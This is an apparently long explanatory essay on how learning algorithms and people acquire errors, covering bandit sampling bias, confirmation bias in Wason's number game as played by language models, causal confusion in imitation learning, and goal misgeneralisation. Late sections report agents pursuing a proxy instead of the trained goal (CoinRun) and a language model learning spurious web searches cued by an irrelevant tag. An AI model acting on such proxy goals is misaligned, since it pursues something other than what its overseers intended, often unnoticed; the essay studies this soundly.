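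In the paper's simplest case, two options pay 1 or 0, with success rates μ1 and μ2. The algorithm tries each once and gives the third try to whichever did better, or to option 1 if they tie. The bias in the estimate for option 1 is

−½ μ1(1 − μ1)μ2.

If both options succeed half the time, the average estimate is 0.4375 instead of 0.5. This error arises when a learning algorithm repeats choices that succeeded and results vary by chance. The calculation uses no human data, so a machine can develop the error independently of people.

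But the direction of the bias depends on whose estimates we look at. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) shows that the bias can become positive when the data also determine when to stop and which option to report. In the ±1 example, the 50 learners who tried the action twice have an average estimate of +0.5. People still using a remedy may therefore overrate it, even if they report their experience honestly, and a language model could inherit the error from their testimonials.

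### Actions a language model rarely tries

Language models enter the same loop during reinforcement learning in post-training, because they learn from their own attempts. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) studied this in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*. They trained small language models from scratch on 9 million text games, so they knew exactly what the models had learned before reinforcement learning began.

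In one such game, a key opens a locked chest 80% of the time. With a probability of 5%, however, the lock has changed, in which case the key never works and a hammer does. After k failures of the key, the probability that the lock has changed is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2^k),

which is 21% after one failure and 57% after two. The hammer is the better choice once this probability exceeds about 44%, so a good player switches after two failures.

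The scripted player in the training games switched with exactly these probabilities, and the models copied it closely, assigning the hammer a probability of 22% after one failure and 56% after two. Reinforcement learning then changed these probabilities to 10% and 77%. Both changes are improvements, so rewarding success didn't simply strengthen the familiar action.

The result was different when the training games seldom showed the switch from the key to the hammer. When the player used the hammer in at most 1 of 232 decisions after two failures, the models did not learn to switch in any of 90 training runs. Reinforcement learning cut the hammer's already small probability by a quarter to a half, because it kept rewarding the key. These models differ from a hot-stove learner, which gives up an action after a bad result, because they hardly tried the hammer at all.

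With four or eight times as much reinforcement learning, 15 of 20 runs learned to switch at the 1-in-232 level. So the failure came from both the training data, which made the right action rare, and the algorithm, which could learn only from what the model tried. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) describes a similar problem in language models rewarded for verifiably correct answers. Training mainly reinforced the answers a model already favoured, and some of those were wrong.

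Language models can also make the opposite mistake to the cat's and repeat an action that has just failed. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested six small models that could call software tools, and all six became more likely to write a call again after seeing it fail. When the models wrote their most probable text, they produced the exact call in 19% of cases after seeing it fail, compared with 0% before. Most of the increase came from the models' tendency to copy the call already in the transcript, and little came from the error message. People also repeat failed actions, but the models' error looks distinct because it comes from copying text.

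### Testing a favoured hypothesis

A belief can also limit the evidence a learner sees by influencing which tests it runs. In 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that 2-4-6 fitted a hidden rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Someone who suspects "numbers that rise by two" and proposes 8-10-12 and then 20-22-24 will hear "yes" each time and become more confident in a wrong answer. Proposing 1-2-3 would expose the mistake, because it fits the rule without rising by two.

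*Failing to Falsify* summarises Wason's results, in which six people got the rule right on their first announcement and 21 found it eventually. The six who were right first time had made an average of 1.79 tests that contradicted their current hypothesis for every test that fitted it, compared with 0.24 for people whose first announcement was wrong. Psychologists usually call this preference for evidence that fits one's hypothesis "confirmation bias".

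In 1987, Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha replied that people can sensibly look for mistakes in a hypothesis by testing cases that fit it, which they called positive tests. Positive tests fail in Wason's game because the typical guess is narrower than the real rule, so every triple that fits the guess also fits the rule. If the rule had been "even numbers that rise by two", then 1-3-5 would have been a positive test of the guess "numbers that rise by two", and the answer "no" would have refuted that guess.

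Positive tests are especially efficient when the target is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 substances cause a rash and a doctor suspects 10 substances, 5 of them correctly. Testing a random suspect exposes a mistake half the time, while testing one of the other 990 substances reveals a missed cause only about once in 200 tries. A learner could pick up the habit of positive testing from many such problems and then fail at Wason's task, much as testing objects one at a time works well for OR machines but badly for AND machines.

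### Language models play the number game

*Failing to Falsify* gave a version of Wason's game to eight language models, three of them both with and without extended reasoning, which makes the paper's count of eleven. Each game began with a triple that fitted at least four plausible rules, such as "all odd" and "mixed signs". The model then alternated between guessing the rule and testing a new triple, for 45 rounds, and each model played 80 games. All the models ran fewer disconfirming tests than confirming ones. Some of the results were:

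| Model | Rules found | Disconfirming tests per confirming test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11% | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-32B, answering directly | 33% | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 41% | 0.14 |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 50% | 0.36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with reasoning | 73% | 0.66 |

Across models and instructions, a higher ratio was associated with finding more rules. But reasoning helped Qwen3-32B find more rules even though its ratio fell by more than two thirds, and the same happened with the two smaller Qwen3 models. Something other than the choice between confirming and disconfirming tests must explain much of the difference in success.

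The ratio also counts some good tests as biased. If a model guesses "descending numbers" and the rule is "all end in 1", testing 9-6-3 counts as confirming, even though the answer is "no" and refutes the guess. The paper defends following Wason's measure because the rules in its games are generally broad, but they included "all end in 1", "all prime numbers" and "all cube numbers". A better measure would count how many plausible rules each test could eliminate, as the information-gain calculation does for the blicket detector.

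The paper also tried two remedies from research on people. Think-in-Opposites tells the model to pick a feature of the last example and test a triple with the opposite feature. Dual-Goal asks the model to find two rules, one for "DAX" triples, which fit the hidden rule, and one for "MED" triples, which don't.

*Failing to Falsify* reports that such instructions raised success from 42% to 56% on average, but those figures match only the six models that used extended reasoning. For the five that answered directly, average success was 19% without the instructions, 25% with Think-in-Opposites and 13% with Dual-Goal. Even where the instructions helped, confirmation bias might not have been the original problem, because changing one feature and seeing whether the answer changes is good practice even for an experimenter without that bias.

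Models could also learn to test this way without the instruction. After further training on tests it had proposed under Think-in-Opposites, Qwen3-32B found 64% of the rules with the ordinary prompt, up from 41%. Its success on a blicket task also rose, from 57% to 77%, although the training had included only number games. (This blicket task had four or eight objects and added a rule under which exactly one blicket must be on the machine.) The smaller Qwen3-8B went from 32% to 34% on the blicket task, which could easily be chance. So the architecture doesn't make confirmatory testing unavoidable, at least in the larger model. But the experiment doesn't show whether the habit originally came from human text.

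### Learning more from good results

People may also give unequal weight to evidence once they have it. Psychologists study this by letting people choose repeatedly between options with uncertain rewards, a task called a bandit after the slot machine. They then fit a learning rule with separate rates for good and bad surprises:

Q ← Q + α₊(r − Q) if r is above Q,

Q ← Q + α₋(r − Q) if r is below Q.

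If the learning rate is 0.3 for better-than-expected results (α₊) and 0.1 for worse-than-expected ones (α₋), the estimate for an option that pays 1 half the time and 0 otherwise settles around 0.75 instead of 0.5. In several studies, people had a higher α₊ than α₋ for options they had chosen themselves. The pattern reversed when they saw the results of options they hadn't chosen, and disappeared when somebody else made the choice.

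*In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters* (Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues, 2024) reports all three patterns in Claude v1.3, a 2023 language model that played slot machines described in text. In the basic task, α₊ was 0.87 and α₋ was 0.10, a larger difference than in people. When the prompt attributed some plays to "someone else", the model weighed the good and bad results of those plays equally.

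The researchers then trained small networks by meta-reinforcement learning, in which an agent plays many different bandit problems and uses the rewards to learn how to learn in new ones. These agents had no human text or choices to copy, but they showed the same three patterns and outperformed both Claude and people. Schubert and colleagues conclude that the asymmetry is a rational response to these tasks.

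Another possibility is that there was no asymmetry. Godara (2025), in *Bias or Optimality?*, starts with a Bayesian learner that initially considers all success rates equally likely. After n results from an option, the next result moves the estimate by 1/(n + 3) of the prediction error, whether the surprise is good or bad, so the first result moves it by a third of the error and the tenth by a twelfth. When Godara fitted the usual rule, which has constant learning rates, to the choices of such learners, the fitted rates showed the same biases that psychologists had found in people.

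The false bias arises because a learner whose estimates change less over time also switches options less often. A rule with constant, equal learning rates predicts too much switching, so a constant-rate rule can match the learner only if it gives good results of chosen options more weight than bad ones.

In data from an earlier experiment, the Bayesian rule was the best fit for more people than any other rule, after the other rules were penalized for their extra parameters. Godara thinks a mixture of real bias and falling learning rates may describe people better, and doesn't conclude that they are Bayesian.

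This objection applies especially to the meta-trained agents, because such training is known to produce nearly Bayesian learners. Schubert and colleagues compared only rules with constant learning rates, so what they measured as optimism may have been ordinary learning that slowed down. Using rules with falling learning rates to refit the choices of Claude and the agents would help settle this.

Godara also proposes a more direct test, in which the learner's last choice is between a familiar option and a new one that pays slightly more. A learner who really overvalues its past choices would keep the familiar option and earn less, which would clearly be an error. Some real optimism could still help in other situations, because a learner who discounts a bad result is more likely to try the option again, which counteracts the hot stove effect.

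### Exploring uncertain options

A more deliberate protection against the hot stove effect is to return to options because one knows little about them. Psychologists call this directed exploration, as opposed to random exploration, which is just variability in choice. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, estimated both kinds with a formula in which the attraction of an option is

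Q + φS + a bonus for repeating the last choice,

where Q is the option's estimated value and S is the uncertainty about it. A learner with a positive φ seeks out uncertain options, and one with a negative φ avoids them.

In an easy task with two options and ten rounds, the language models performed about as well as the 45 human participants. Letting the models reason before they chose generally increased directed exploration, in some cases beyond the human level. In a harder task with four options whose payoffs drifted over 300 rounds, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 had a negative φ, meaning they avoided uncertain options, even when they reasoned in writing first. This avoidance hurts performance when payoffs drift, because an option that paid badly 50 rounds ago may since have become the best.

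In the harder task, the 31 people lost the least compared with always making the best choice. Extended reasoning brought Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 closer to human performance and ahead of three standard bandit algorithms, which are designed for payoffs that don't drift. The negative φ is less certain than these scores because the formula includes a bonus only for repeating the last choice. A habit of returning to options chosen a few rounds earlier could therefore also look like avoidance of uncertainty.

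Exploration can also mean looking for things that make further discoveries possible. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast to Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) studied this using the video game Little Alchemy 2, in which players combine elements to create new ones, such as water and fire to make steam. Only 3,452 of 259,560 combinations work. In 500 tries, human players discovered 42 elements on average, GPT-4o discovered 35, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 discovered 177.

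Most of the models mainly chose elements they had rarely used. People also favoured elements likely to lead to many others, and o1 did so even more strongly. "Human", for example, leads to 83 new elements, while "alien" leads to one. Making the models' choices more random helped only moderately, because most of the additional combinations they tried produced nothing.

Players have published the game's recipes online, so o1 may have recalled some of them instead of discovering them. But GPT-4o probably learned from similar text and still found fewer elements than people did. o1's result and GPT-5's later success on AND machines suggest that a model can learn from human text and still explore better than the average person.

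## Learning from the recorded actions of others

A learner can also skip exploration and copy an expert, which is called imitation learning. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, a program learns from recordings to predict what the expert did in each situation, then does what it predicts. The recordings contain the expert's actions but not the reasons for them, so the program can learn to predict the right actions from the wrong cues.

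### A brake light mistaken for a reason to brake

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example of causal confusion, which means acting on a spurious cue because the training data did not separate it from the real cause. Two programs learn to drive from the same recordings. One gets images of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other gets the same images with the dashboard covered. Both predict the recorded driver's actions well, but only the second drives well, because the first has learned to brake when the brake light is on.

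A made-up example shows why a program might learn to rely on the light. Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames, the driver brakes for ten pedestrians, and each stop lasts 20 frames. In every frame, the light shows whether the brake was on in the frame before. The rule "brake if the light is on" fails only in the first frame of each stop and the first frame after it, so it predicts 980 of the 1,000 frames correctly. A rule based on pedestrians, who are small and hard to make out in a picture, might do worse. But when a program that has learned the light rule drives, the light is off at the start, so the program never brakes and the light never comes on.

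In the recordings, the brake light is correlated with the driver's next action because both depend on what happened a moment earlier, when a pedestrian stepped out and the driver braked. That earlier event is a confounder. Once the program is driving, its own actions control the light, so the light no longer indicates whether a pedestrian has stepped out.

Although the program learned from a person, it didn't inherit its mistake of treating the brake light as a reason to brake, because the driver never braked for that reason. A human learner is unlikely to make this mistake, since anyone who knows what a brake light is for knows that braking turns it on.

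### More information, worse results

De Haan and colleagues tested the idea on five simulated tasks, including the Atari game Pong and a hopping one-legged robot. Some imitators received the usual input, while others also received the expert's previous action, as an extra number or as a symbol in the corner of the screen. Both groups had the same design and demonstrations, and both learned to predict the expert almost perfectly. The imitators with the extra input either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others or never did. In Pong, they predicted the expert better than the others but played worse. The experts were themselves reinforcement-learning agents, so this error can arise without any human data.

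The paper also reprints results from an earlier study of driving in a realistic video game, in which some imitators could see the car's recent path:

| | With recent path | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting the expert (perplexity) | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

A more careful analysis of the recordings might not have caught the problem. In one task, where a car has to climb a hill, the spurious input carried 0.65 bits of information about the expert's next action, while the two real causes carried 0.38 and 0.71. After the researchers accounted for the previous state and action, all three fell below 0.03 bits. The present state followed so exactly from the past that it added almost no information, so researchers using a standard test would have concluded that none of the three was a cause.

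### Finding the real cause

De Haan and colleagues address this problem by intervening. Each of a situation's n features may or may not be a cause of the expert's action, so there are 2ⁿ possible causal graphs. They trained one network with random sets of features hidden, so that it could act according to any of these graphs, and then searched for the right one in two ways. They either asked the expert what to do in situations where the graphs predicted the most different actions, or let the network act on different graphs and compared the total rewards. For the car, the first method amounts to switching on the brake light and seeing whether the driver brakes.

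Comparing rewards identified the real causes in the two simplest tasks after tens of trial runs. Asking the expert helped in those tasks too, but not in the Atari games. Both methods also depend on a model that represents the features separately. Camera images consist only of pixels, so a network must first learn to treat the light and the pedestrian as separate things.

Later work needs less from the expert. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, intervene only by choosing the state in which each demonstration begins. They then hide any feature that shows no sign of influencing what the expert does next. Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025), in *CIVIL*, let the teacher give reasons. In their example, a robot watches a person pick up a cup that always stands beside a bowl. An ordinary imitator may learn to reach for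 the place next to the bowl. In *CIVIL*, the teacher attaches a marker to the cup or says "pick up the cup", and the robot uses this to filter what it sees.

Sometimes the recordings already include cases that separate the cue from the cause. In the driving example, 20 frames contradict the brake-light rule, but they have little influence among the other 980. In *Can Active Sampling Reduce Causal Confusion in Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Gupta, Rudner and colleagues (2023) trained agents on fixed recordings and showed them the cases they were uncertain about more often. This reduced causal confusion much faster than random sampling, which also reduced it eventually. They suggest that the confusion may be mainly a product of the optimisation procedure. That can only be true if the data include some cases that separate the cue from the cause, as theirs did. If the light had matched the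 driver's action in every frame, showing some frames more often would not have helped.

### Repeating the last action

Even without a brake light, a program that learns to drive by imitating an expert can tell what the expert has just done, because two successive camera frames show whether the car is slowing down. The program then learns to repeat the previous action, because experts usually do. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem. In a related failure, the car stops and never starts again, because stationary cars in the recordings mostly stay stationary.

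Removing the history doesn't work when a task requires a robot to remember what it has done. In *BPP*, Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) gave robots such tasks, including entering a seven-digit password on buttons that change places. They expected it would help to train the robot's network to report how many buttons it had pressed. The network got better at this on new recordings of experts, but the robot's success rate fell from 56% to 19%. After a mistake, the robot's own history no longer resembled any in the recordings, and the count became unreliable.

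Mark and colleagues therefore blame the data, which cover only a tiny part of the possible histories, whereas Gupta and colleagues blame optimisation. The two explanations suit different cases, since reweighting can't supply histories that nobody recorded. *BPP* addresses the missing histories by showing the robot only a few key moments, such as each press of a button, so that a clumsy attempt and a smooth one look alike.

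Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) call this problem "a standing hazard of imitation learning" in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*. They gave a robot a small module that learns from a human operator's corrections. In simulation, the robot placed a pad on its target in 57.5% of attempts without the module and 95% with it. When the module also received the robot's planned action, success fell to 40%.

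Guo and colleagues prove that a module given the planned action can cancel it and substitute its own, so learning the correction becomes the same problem as learning the whole task, which is too hard for a small module. They attribute the failure to causal confusion, but their proof shows a failure to build on what the robot has already learned, and that needn't involve a mistaken cause.

### Two boxes and an informed expert

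The brake-light program went wrong because it had too much information, but an imitator can also go wrong because it has too little. In *Shaking the foundations* (2021), Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues describe two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert is told which box holds the prize and always opens that one. A program learns from recordings of the expert's choices and their results, but the recordings don't include what the expert was told.

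As a predictor, the program is flawless. If it sees the expert open the left box, it can infer where the prize is:

P(prize left | expert opens left) = (1 × 0.5) / (1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5) = 1.

Now the program has to play. It doesn't know where the prize is, so it gives each box a 50% chance of being the expert's choice and picks the left one at random. If it then puts its own choice into the same formula, it becomes certain that the prize is on the left. It would have become equally certain about the right. The correct calculation treats the choice as an intervention, which removes the arrow from the prize's location to the choice:

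P(prize left | do(open left)) = P(prize left) = 0.5.

Ortega and colleagues call the mistake a self-delusion. The recordings are accurate and the expert is always right, so there is no human error to inherit. More recordings wouldn't help, because the formula was correct for the expert's choices and became wrong when the program applied it to its own.

With repeated choices, the delusion can outweigh the evidence. The paper's second example has five slot machines, one of which pays 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows the best machine and plays it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. Suppose the program tries machine 3 and keeps losing. From the paper's numbers, one can calculate how probable it should find it that machine 3 is the best:

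| Losses in a row on machine 3 | Own choices count as evidence | Own choices are interventions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 33% | 8% |
| 2 | 50% | 3% |
| 3 | 67% | 1% |

Each choice of machine 3 multiplies its odds against any other machine by six, because an expert would be six times as likely to choose it if it were the best. Each loss divides those odds by three. A losing play therefore doubles the odds, so the program becomes more confident in machine 3 as it loses, which is the opposite of the hot stove effect. In two of the paper's three sample runs, the deluded program settled on a wrong machine, in one case playing it 19 times out of 20.

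The delusion disappears if the program can see whatever the expert saw. When it can't, Ortega and colleagues propose that the program act first and the expert then say what they would have done, which teaches the program not to infer anything from its own choice. This method requires a live expert, and they left learning only from recordings as an open problem.

Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, offer a partial solution. They imagine a program that learns to set air fares from past fares. The pricing experts knew about seasonal events that the records omit, and the fares also moved with operating costs that the experts didn't know about. Past fares help the program guess what the experts knew, but they also carry the cost fluctuations, which it shouldn't imitate. If costs more than k steps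 apart are unrelated, history from before that point can't predict the current fluctuation. The method therefore looks for a policy π whose errors the older history h₍t−k₎ can't predict:

E[aₜ − π(hₜ) | h₍t−k₎] = 0,

where aₜ is the recorded action and hₜ the full history. The user has to know k or a safe upper limit for it, and the fluctuations must simply add to the expert's intended action.

*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) extended another family of corrections to longer tasks. In its tests, every method that ignored confounding failed to learn anything useful. The test environments contained confounders by design, so the result indicates how bad the problem can get but not how common it is.

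### Language models and their own words

A language model also learns from writers who knew things that the text doesn't mention, and then continues from words it has produced itself. In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that has to name the author of a research paper, doesn't know, and guesses "Maxwell". People who write that Maxwell is the author usually have a reason, so the most likely continuation is what somebody who knew it was Maxwell would write, and the model goes on to write text that supports its guess.

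Post-training should weaken this effect, because the model learns from what follows its own outputs. Douglas and colleagues tested this on a small network trained on games in which experts opened a padlock with 15 switches. The experts knew the code, but five of its digits changed from game to game, so the network could only guess them. It still predicted that the lock would open once it had set the switches. After further training on its own attempts, a measure of this delusion fell from 1.39 to 0.18. The network didn't get noticeably better at opening the lock (16% before and 17% after), but it stopped predicting success.

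The same paper describes a related mistake about one's own future actions. In a three-round game, a player who chooses diamonds every round always wins, while a player who starts with hearts wins half the time, whatever they choose later. Any other sequence loses. Among players who choose at random, two thirds of the winners started with hearts, so a program that imitates winners usually starts with hearts too. It acts as if it will play the later rounds as badly as the people it learned from. If it retrains repeatedly on its own wins, the probability that it starts with diamonds rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5.

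Neither experiment used a full-scale language model, and the evidence from larger models is less direct. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models doing a long series of simple steps make more errors when their earlier errors are still in the text, and that asking them to check their work doesn't fully fix this. According to the summary in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), larger models were no less prone to the effect, but letting the models reason before answering removed it.

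This resembles self-delusion in that the model's own output changes what it does next, but the inference may be different. A text full of mistakes suggests a careless writer, so a good predictor of text would assign a higher probability to further mistakes. This model performs badly because it continues the text as a careless writer would, whereas the Maxwell model is overconfident because it continues like an expert. Reasoning first may help because reinforcement learning on its own outputs corrected the model, or simply because the model works out each step afresh.

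*Agentic Critical Training* (2026) describes a language model that was trained by imitation to do household tasks in a simulation and repeated a failed action until the episode ended. With the paper's additional training, the model found the cause of the failure and corrected itself. In another test, the researchers inserted plausible but wrong reasoning before the model chose between two actions. The original model followed this reasoning 82% of the time, compared with 28% for a model with the additional training. So training can make a model less dependent on what it appears to have just written. But the inserted text also contained arguments, and a model could follow bad arguments without mistaking them for its own.

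In a cleaner test using the two boxes, researchers could tell a model either that a coin flip had determined its choice or that an informed expert had made it, then ask where the prize is. Only a deluded model would give the same confident answer both times. A model could in principle learn the difference, since chat formats mark which words are its own.

### Children who copy useless steps

People also copy too much. In 2005, the psychologists Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed young chimpanzees and children aged three and four how to get a reward out of a box. The demonstration included poking a stick into a hole at the top, which achieved nothing. When the box was transparent, making this visible, the chimpanzees mostly skipped the step but the children still copied it. Psychologists call this over-imitation. Derek Lyons and colleagues (2007) found that children kept doing it even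 after being told to leave out unnecessary steps, and argued that children automatically treat an adult's deliberate actions as causally necessary.

If Lyons and colleagues are right, the children reason somewhat like the program watching the two boxes. An adult who does something on purpose probably knows why, so the action is evidence that it works. This inference is sound for the program as long as the expert is acting, and it works well for children with most unfamiliar objects. Because the evidence comes from someone else's action, the inference isn't self-delusion.

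Over-imitation also differs from the brake-light mistake, because the child is wrong about what the action achieves, whereas the driving program was wrong about what prompted the expert to act. A behavioural clone would also copy the useless poke, but only because its training rewards matching the expert. Other psychologists think that children copy to fit in, or because they think the poke is part of how the task is done, like a rule in a game. If so, over-imitation need not involve a causal error.

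### Acting to get good news

Adults sometimes treat their own actions as evidence. In a 1984 experiment by George Quattrone and Amos Tversky, students held an arm in cold water for as long as they could bear, before and after exercise. In between, some heard that people with a healthy type of heart tolerate the cold longer after exercise, and others heard that they tolerate it for less time. Most students changed their times in the direction that indicated a healthy heart, although their times couldn't affect what type of heart they had.

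The causal graph is the same as for the two boxes. A hidden fact (the type of heart, or the prize's location) normally influences the action, and acting deliberately breaks that connection. But the students and the program seem to reach the error differently. Most students denied having tried to change their times, and those who denied it were more likely to conclude that their hearts were healthy. People apparently know that a deliberate act is not evidence of the hidden fact, so they hide the intention from themselves because they want good news. The program's error involves no such wish, and it would become just as certain of bad news. The students' inference was also partly justified, since nobody completely controls their tolerance of pain and the time they managed was some evidence.

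In simpler cases, the human nervous system keeps track of what it has caused. Ortega and colleagues point out that the brain sends a copy of each motor command to the senses, which may be why people can't tickle themselves.

### Learning to experiment from recordings

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) showed in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that a program that only watches can learn to find causes if the recordings include experiments. In each game, their expert faced five variables connected by a new causal graph. It set each variable in turn, watched what changed, and used the results to make one chosen variable as large as possible. A program learned to imitate the expert from recordings in which variable D never influenced variable E.

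In the test, the program did its own experiments on graphs in which D was the best way to raise E. It earned close to the highest possible reward, and its choices matched the optimal strategy better than simpler rules, such as repeating whatever had produced the highest value. In a version with ten variables, the program also learned to test only the five that mattered in each game, even when those five formed a combination it had never seen.

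This is consistent with the two-box result because the two experts had different information. The expert with the boxes acted on information hidden from the imitator. Lampinen and colleagues' expert started each game without knowing the graph and based its later choices on results that the imitator could also see. Its actions therefore revealed nothing that the imitator's own actions wouldn't, so the imitator could safely copy them.

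Programs could learn harder cases when they were also trained on explanations. In one task, the rewarded object always differed from the others in colour, shape and texture at once, so the recordings couldn't show which property mattered. Programs that also learned to predict explanations mentioning shape later chose by shape. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model with no post-training, succeeded at a text version of a related task after four worked examples. It could apply the strategy to a property that had never been the right one in the examples, but only when the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

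Text written by people contains many experiments with explanations, from scientific papers to accounts of fixing a computer, so a language model can learn from it how to test a causal claim as well as how to get one wrong. Lampinen and colleagues caution that their graphs were small and that learning by acting is often more effective. They also chose worked examples that performed well, so their result shows only what the language model could do with a good prompt.

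## Acting on cues that happened to go with reward

An imitator can mistake a brake light for a reason to brake because it never gets to switch the light on and see what happens. An agent that learns by trial and error does intervene. Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023) note in *Causal Reinforcement Learning* that such agents can sometimes estimate the effects of their interventions directly, but warn that spurious correlations may still mislead them.

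The protection is limited because the agent controls only its own actions, not where the rewarded object is, what colour it is or what stands next to it. If two features of the environment always occur together, every action that reaches one also reaches the other, and the agent can't learn which one brings the reward, however much it practises.

### A coin at the end of every level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed this with CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles. Its only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still got through the levels competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this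 goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but uses them to pursue something other than the reward it trained on.

In training, the agent got the reward when it ran to the end of the level and got nothing when it stopped halfway. Its experience fitted "the coin gives the reward" and "reaching the end gives the reward" equally well, so neither is the correct inference without a further assumption. A person would probably suspect the coin, from experience of money and other games. The agent had no such experience, so the outcome depended on which rule was easier for its algorithm to learn.

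Two parts of the same agent learned different cues. The "actor" chooses actions, and the "critic" estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimates were highest at the end of a level, and a visible coin did not noticeably change them. When the researchers made the final wall permeable, the critic's estimate peaked just in front of it, but the actor ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. The actor had apparently learned to move right and the critic to associate the wall with reward, so describing the agent as having one belief about what causes reward would be misleading.

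In a third test, the agents learned to reach a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They chose the gem 89% of the time, which looks like a preference for colour over shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents on a simpler version and found a different explanation. These agents received each image as separate red, green and blue values, in which yellow is red plus green, and many seem to have found the line through just one of these channels. When they had to choose between the yellow gem and a green line, many preferred the line and others the gem, although their training differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's starting values and the mazes it sees.

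This error differs from human ones, because people don't see yellow as separate amounts of red and green. The agents had learned from no human data, so the error came from the algorithm and an ambiguous environment. Changing the random seed alone could change which cue an agent learned, which makes a single training run weak evidence of which cues an algorithm favours.

### Cues that an agent creates itself

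The designers of CoinRun's training levels built the spurious cue into them. In *Bad Habits* (2023), Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek show that an agent can also create one by settling into a routine. Their agent has to reach the green or purple goal at the far end of a maze that matches the colour of a signal. It sees the signal only at the start but can remember it. It earns 1 point for reaching the right goal, and loses 1 for the wrong goal and 0.1 for every step.

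In a maze, a trained agent goes up after a green signal and down after a purple one, then follows the shortest path. From the second step onwards, its location reveals which signal it saw, so it can ignore the signal and still always choose correctly. When researchers put ice in the middle of the maze, the agent slipped between the upper and lower paths. Its performance dropped because its location no longer matched the signal.

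Suau and colleagues call this policy confounding (a policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions). The signal determines which goal gives the reward and, through the policy, where the agent is. An agent that moved at random would find no connection between its location and the right goal. Choosing by coin flip protected the pill-dispensing agent in the same way, but most agents stop choosing at random once they find something that works.

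The paper compares the effect to a person who means to drive to the shops on a Sunday but sets off for work instead. The two errors may be convergent, since both come from repeating a route that usually works. But the driver knows where the shop is and will notice the mistake, whereas the agent may have learned to ignore the information it would need to correct itself.

Developers can look for such cues by making the interventions that the agent couldn't make. *ReCCoVER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) gives the example of a medical system that learns to recommend emergency care for arm pain, because arm pain often accompanies a heart attack. The method changes the value of one feature, such as by removing the arm pain from a heart patient, and checks whether the agent's decisions get worse. It also trains agents without certain features, to test whether they do better. Deleting arm pain from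 the input wouldn't work, because the system needs it for patients who have injured an arm.

### A tag that triggers a web search

Language models can also learn spurious cues from reward, and they start with associations learned from text. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 500 factual and 500 mathematical questions. The model could search the web or run Python code, and it earned a reward of 1 for a correct final answer. In each training run, the researchers attached one piece of irrelevant text to all the factual questions and left the mathematical ones unchanged. They then tested the model on mathematical questions with and without that text. The table shows how often it searched the web.

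| Text attached to factual questions in training | DeepMath: with text / without | GSM8K: with text / without |
|---|---|---|
| A source tag reading "WEB_INDEX_742" | 22.6% / 2.7% | 40.1% / 0.9% |
| A tag reading "REFERENCE" | 9.5% / 1.8% | 21.3% / 1.2% |
| An instruction on how to mark the final answer | 23.4% / 1.7% | 9.5% / 0.0% |

The mathematical training questions came from DeepMath, while GSM8K is a separate set of simpler word problems. The largest increase in the search rate was 39.2 percentage points. The text changed the search rate by less than 2 points in the original model and in one trained on the same questions without any added text.

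The training algorithm has the model attempt each question eight times and makes the more successful attempts more likely. On factual questions, attempts that included a search presumably succeeded more often, so the model learned to search after those prompts, all of which contained the tag. No math question had the tag in training, so the model never lost reward by relying on it, just as the CoinRun agent never lost reward by running past a coin. Even in the test, the needless searches did little harm. On GSM8K, the model with the "WEB_INDEX" tag answered 83.0% of the tagged questions correctly and 84.4% of the untagged ones, so anyone checking only the answers could easily have missed the problem.

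The shortcut didn't form for Python. When Yang and colleagues instead attached text that suggested programming, such as the first line of a Python script, to the mathematical questions, the model ran hardly any more needless code on factual questions than the control models did. They attribute the difference to how much the model learned on each type of question. Over the 30 training steps, accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but stayed between 45% and 50% on mathematical ones. If using Python doesn't raise the reward, training would do little to connect Python with a tag. But the two tools may differ in other ways, and a better test would be to continue training until the model improved at mathematics and then check for the shortcut again.

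The meaning of the text also mattered. When the researchers attached the programming text to the factual questions, which the model did learn to answer, needless searches rose by at most 3.5 points. The text was still perfectly correlated with the tool, but a line from a Python script has little to do with searching the web.

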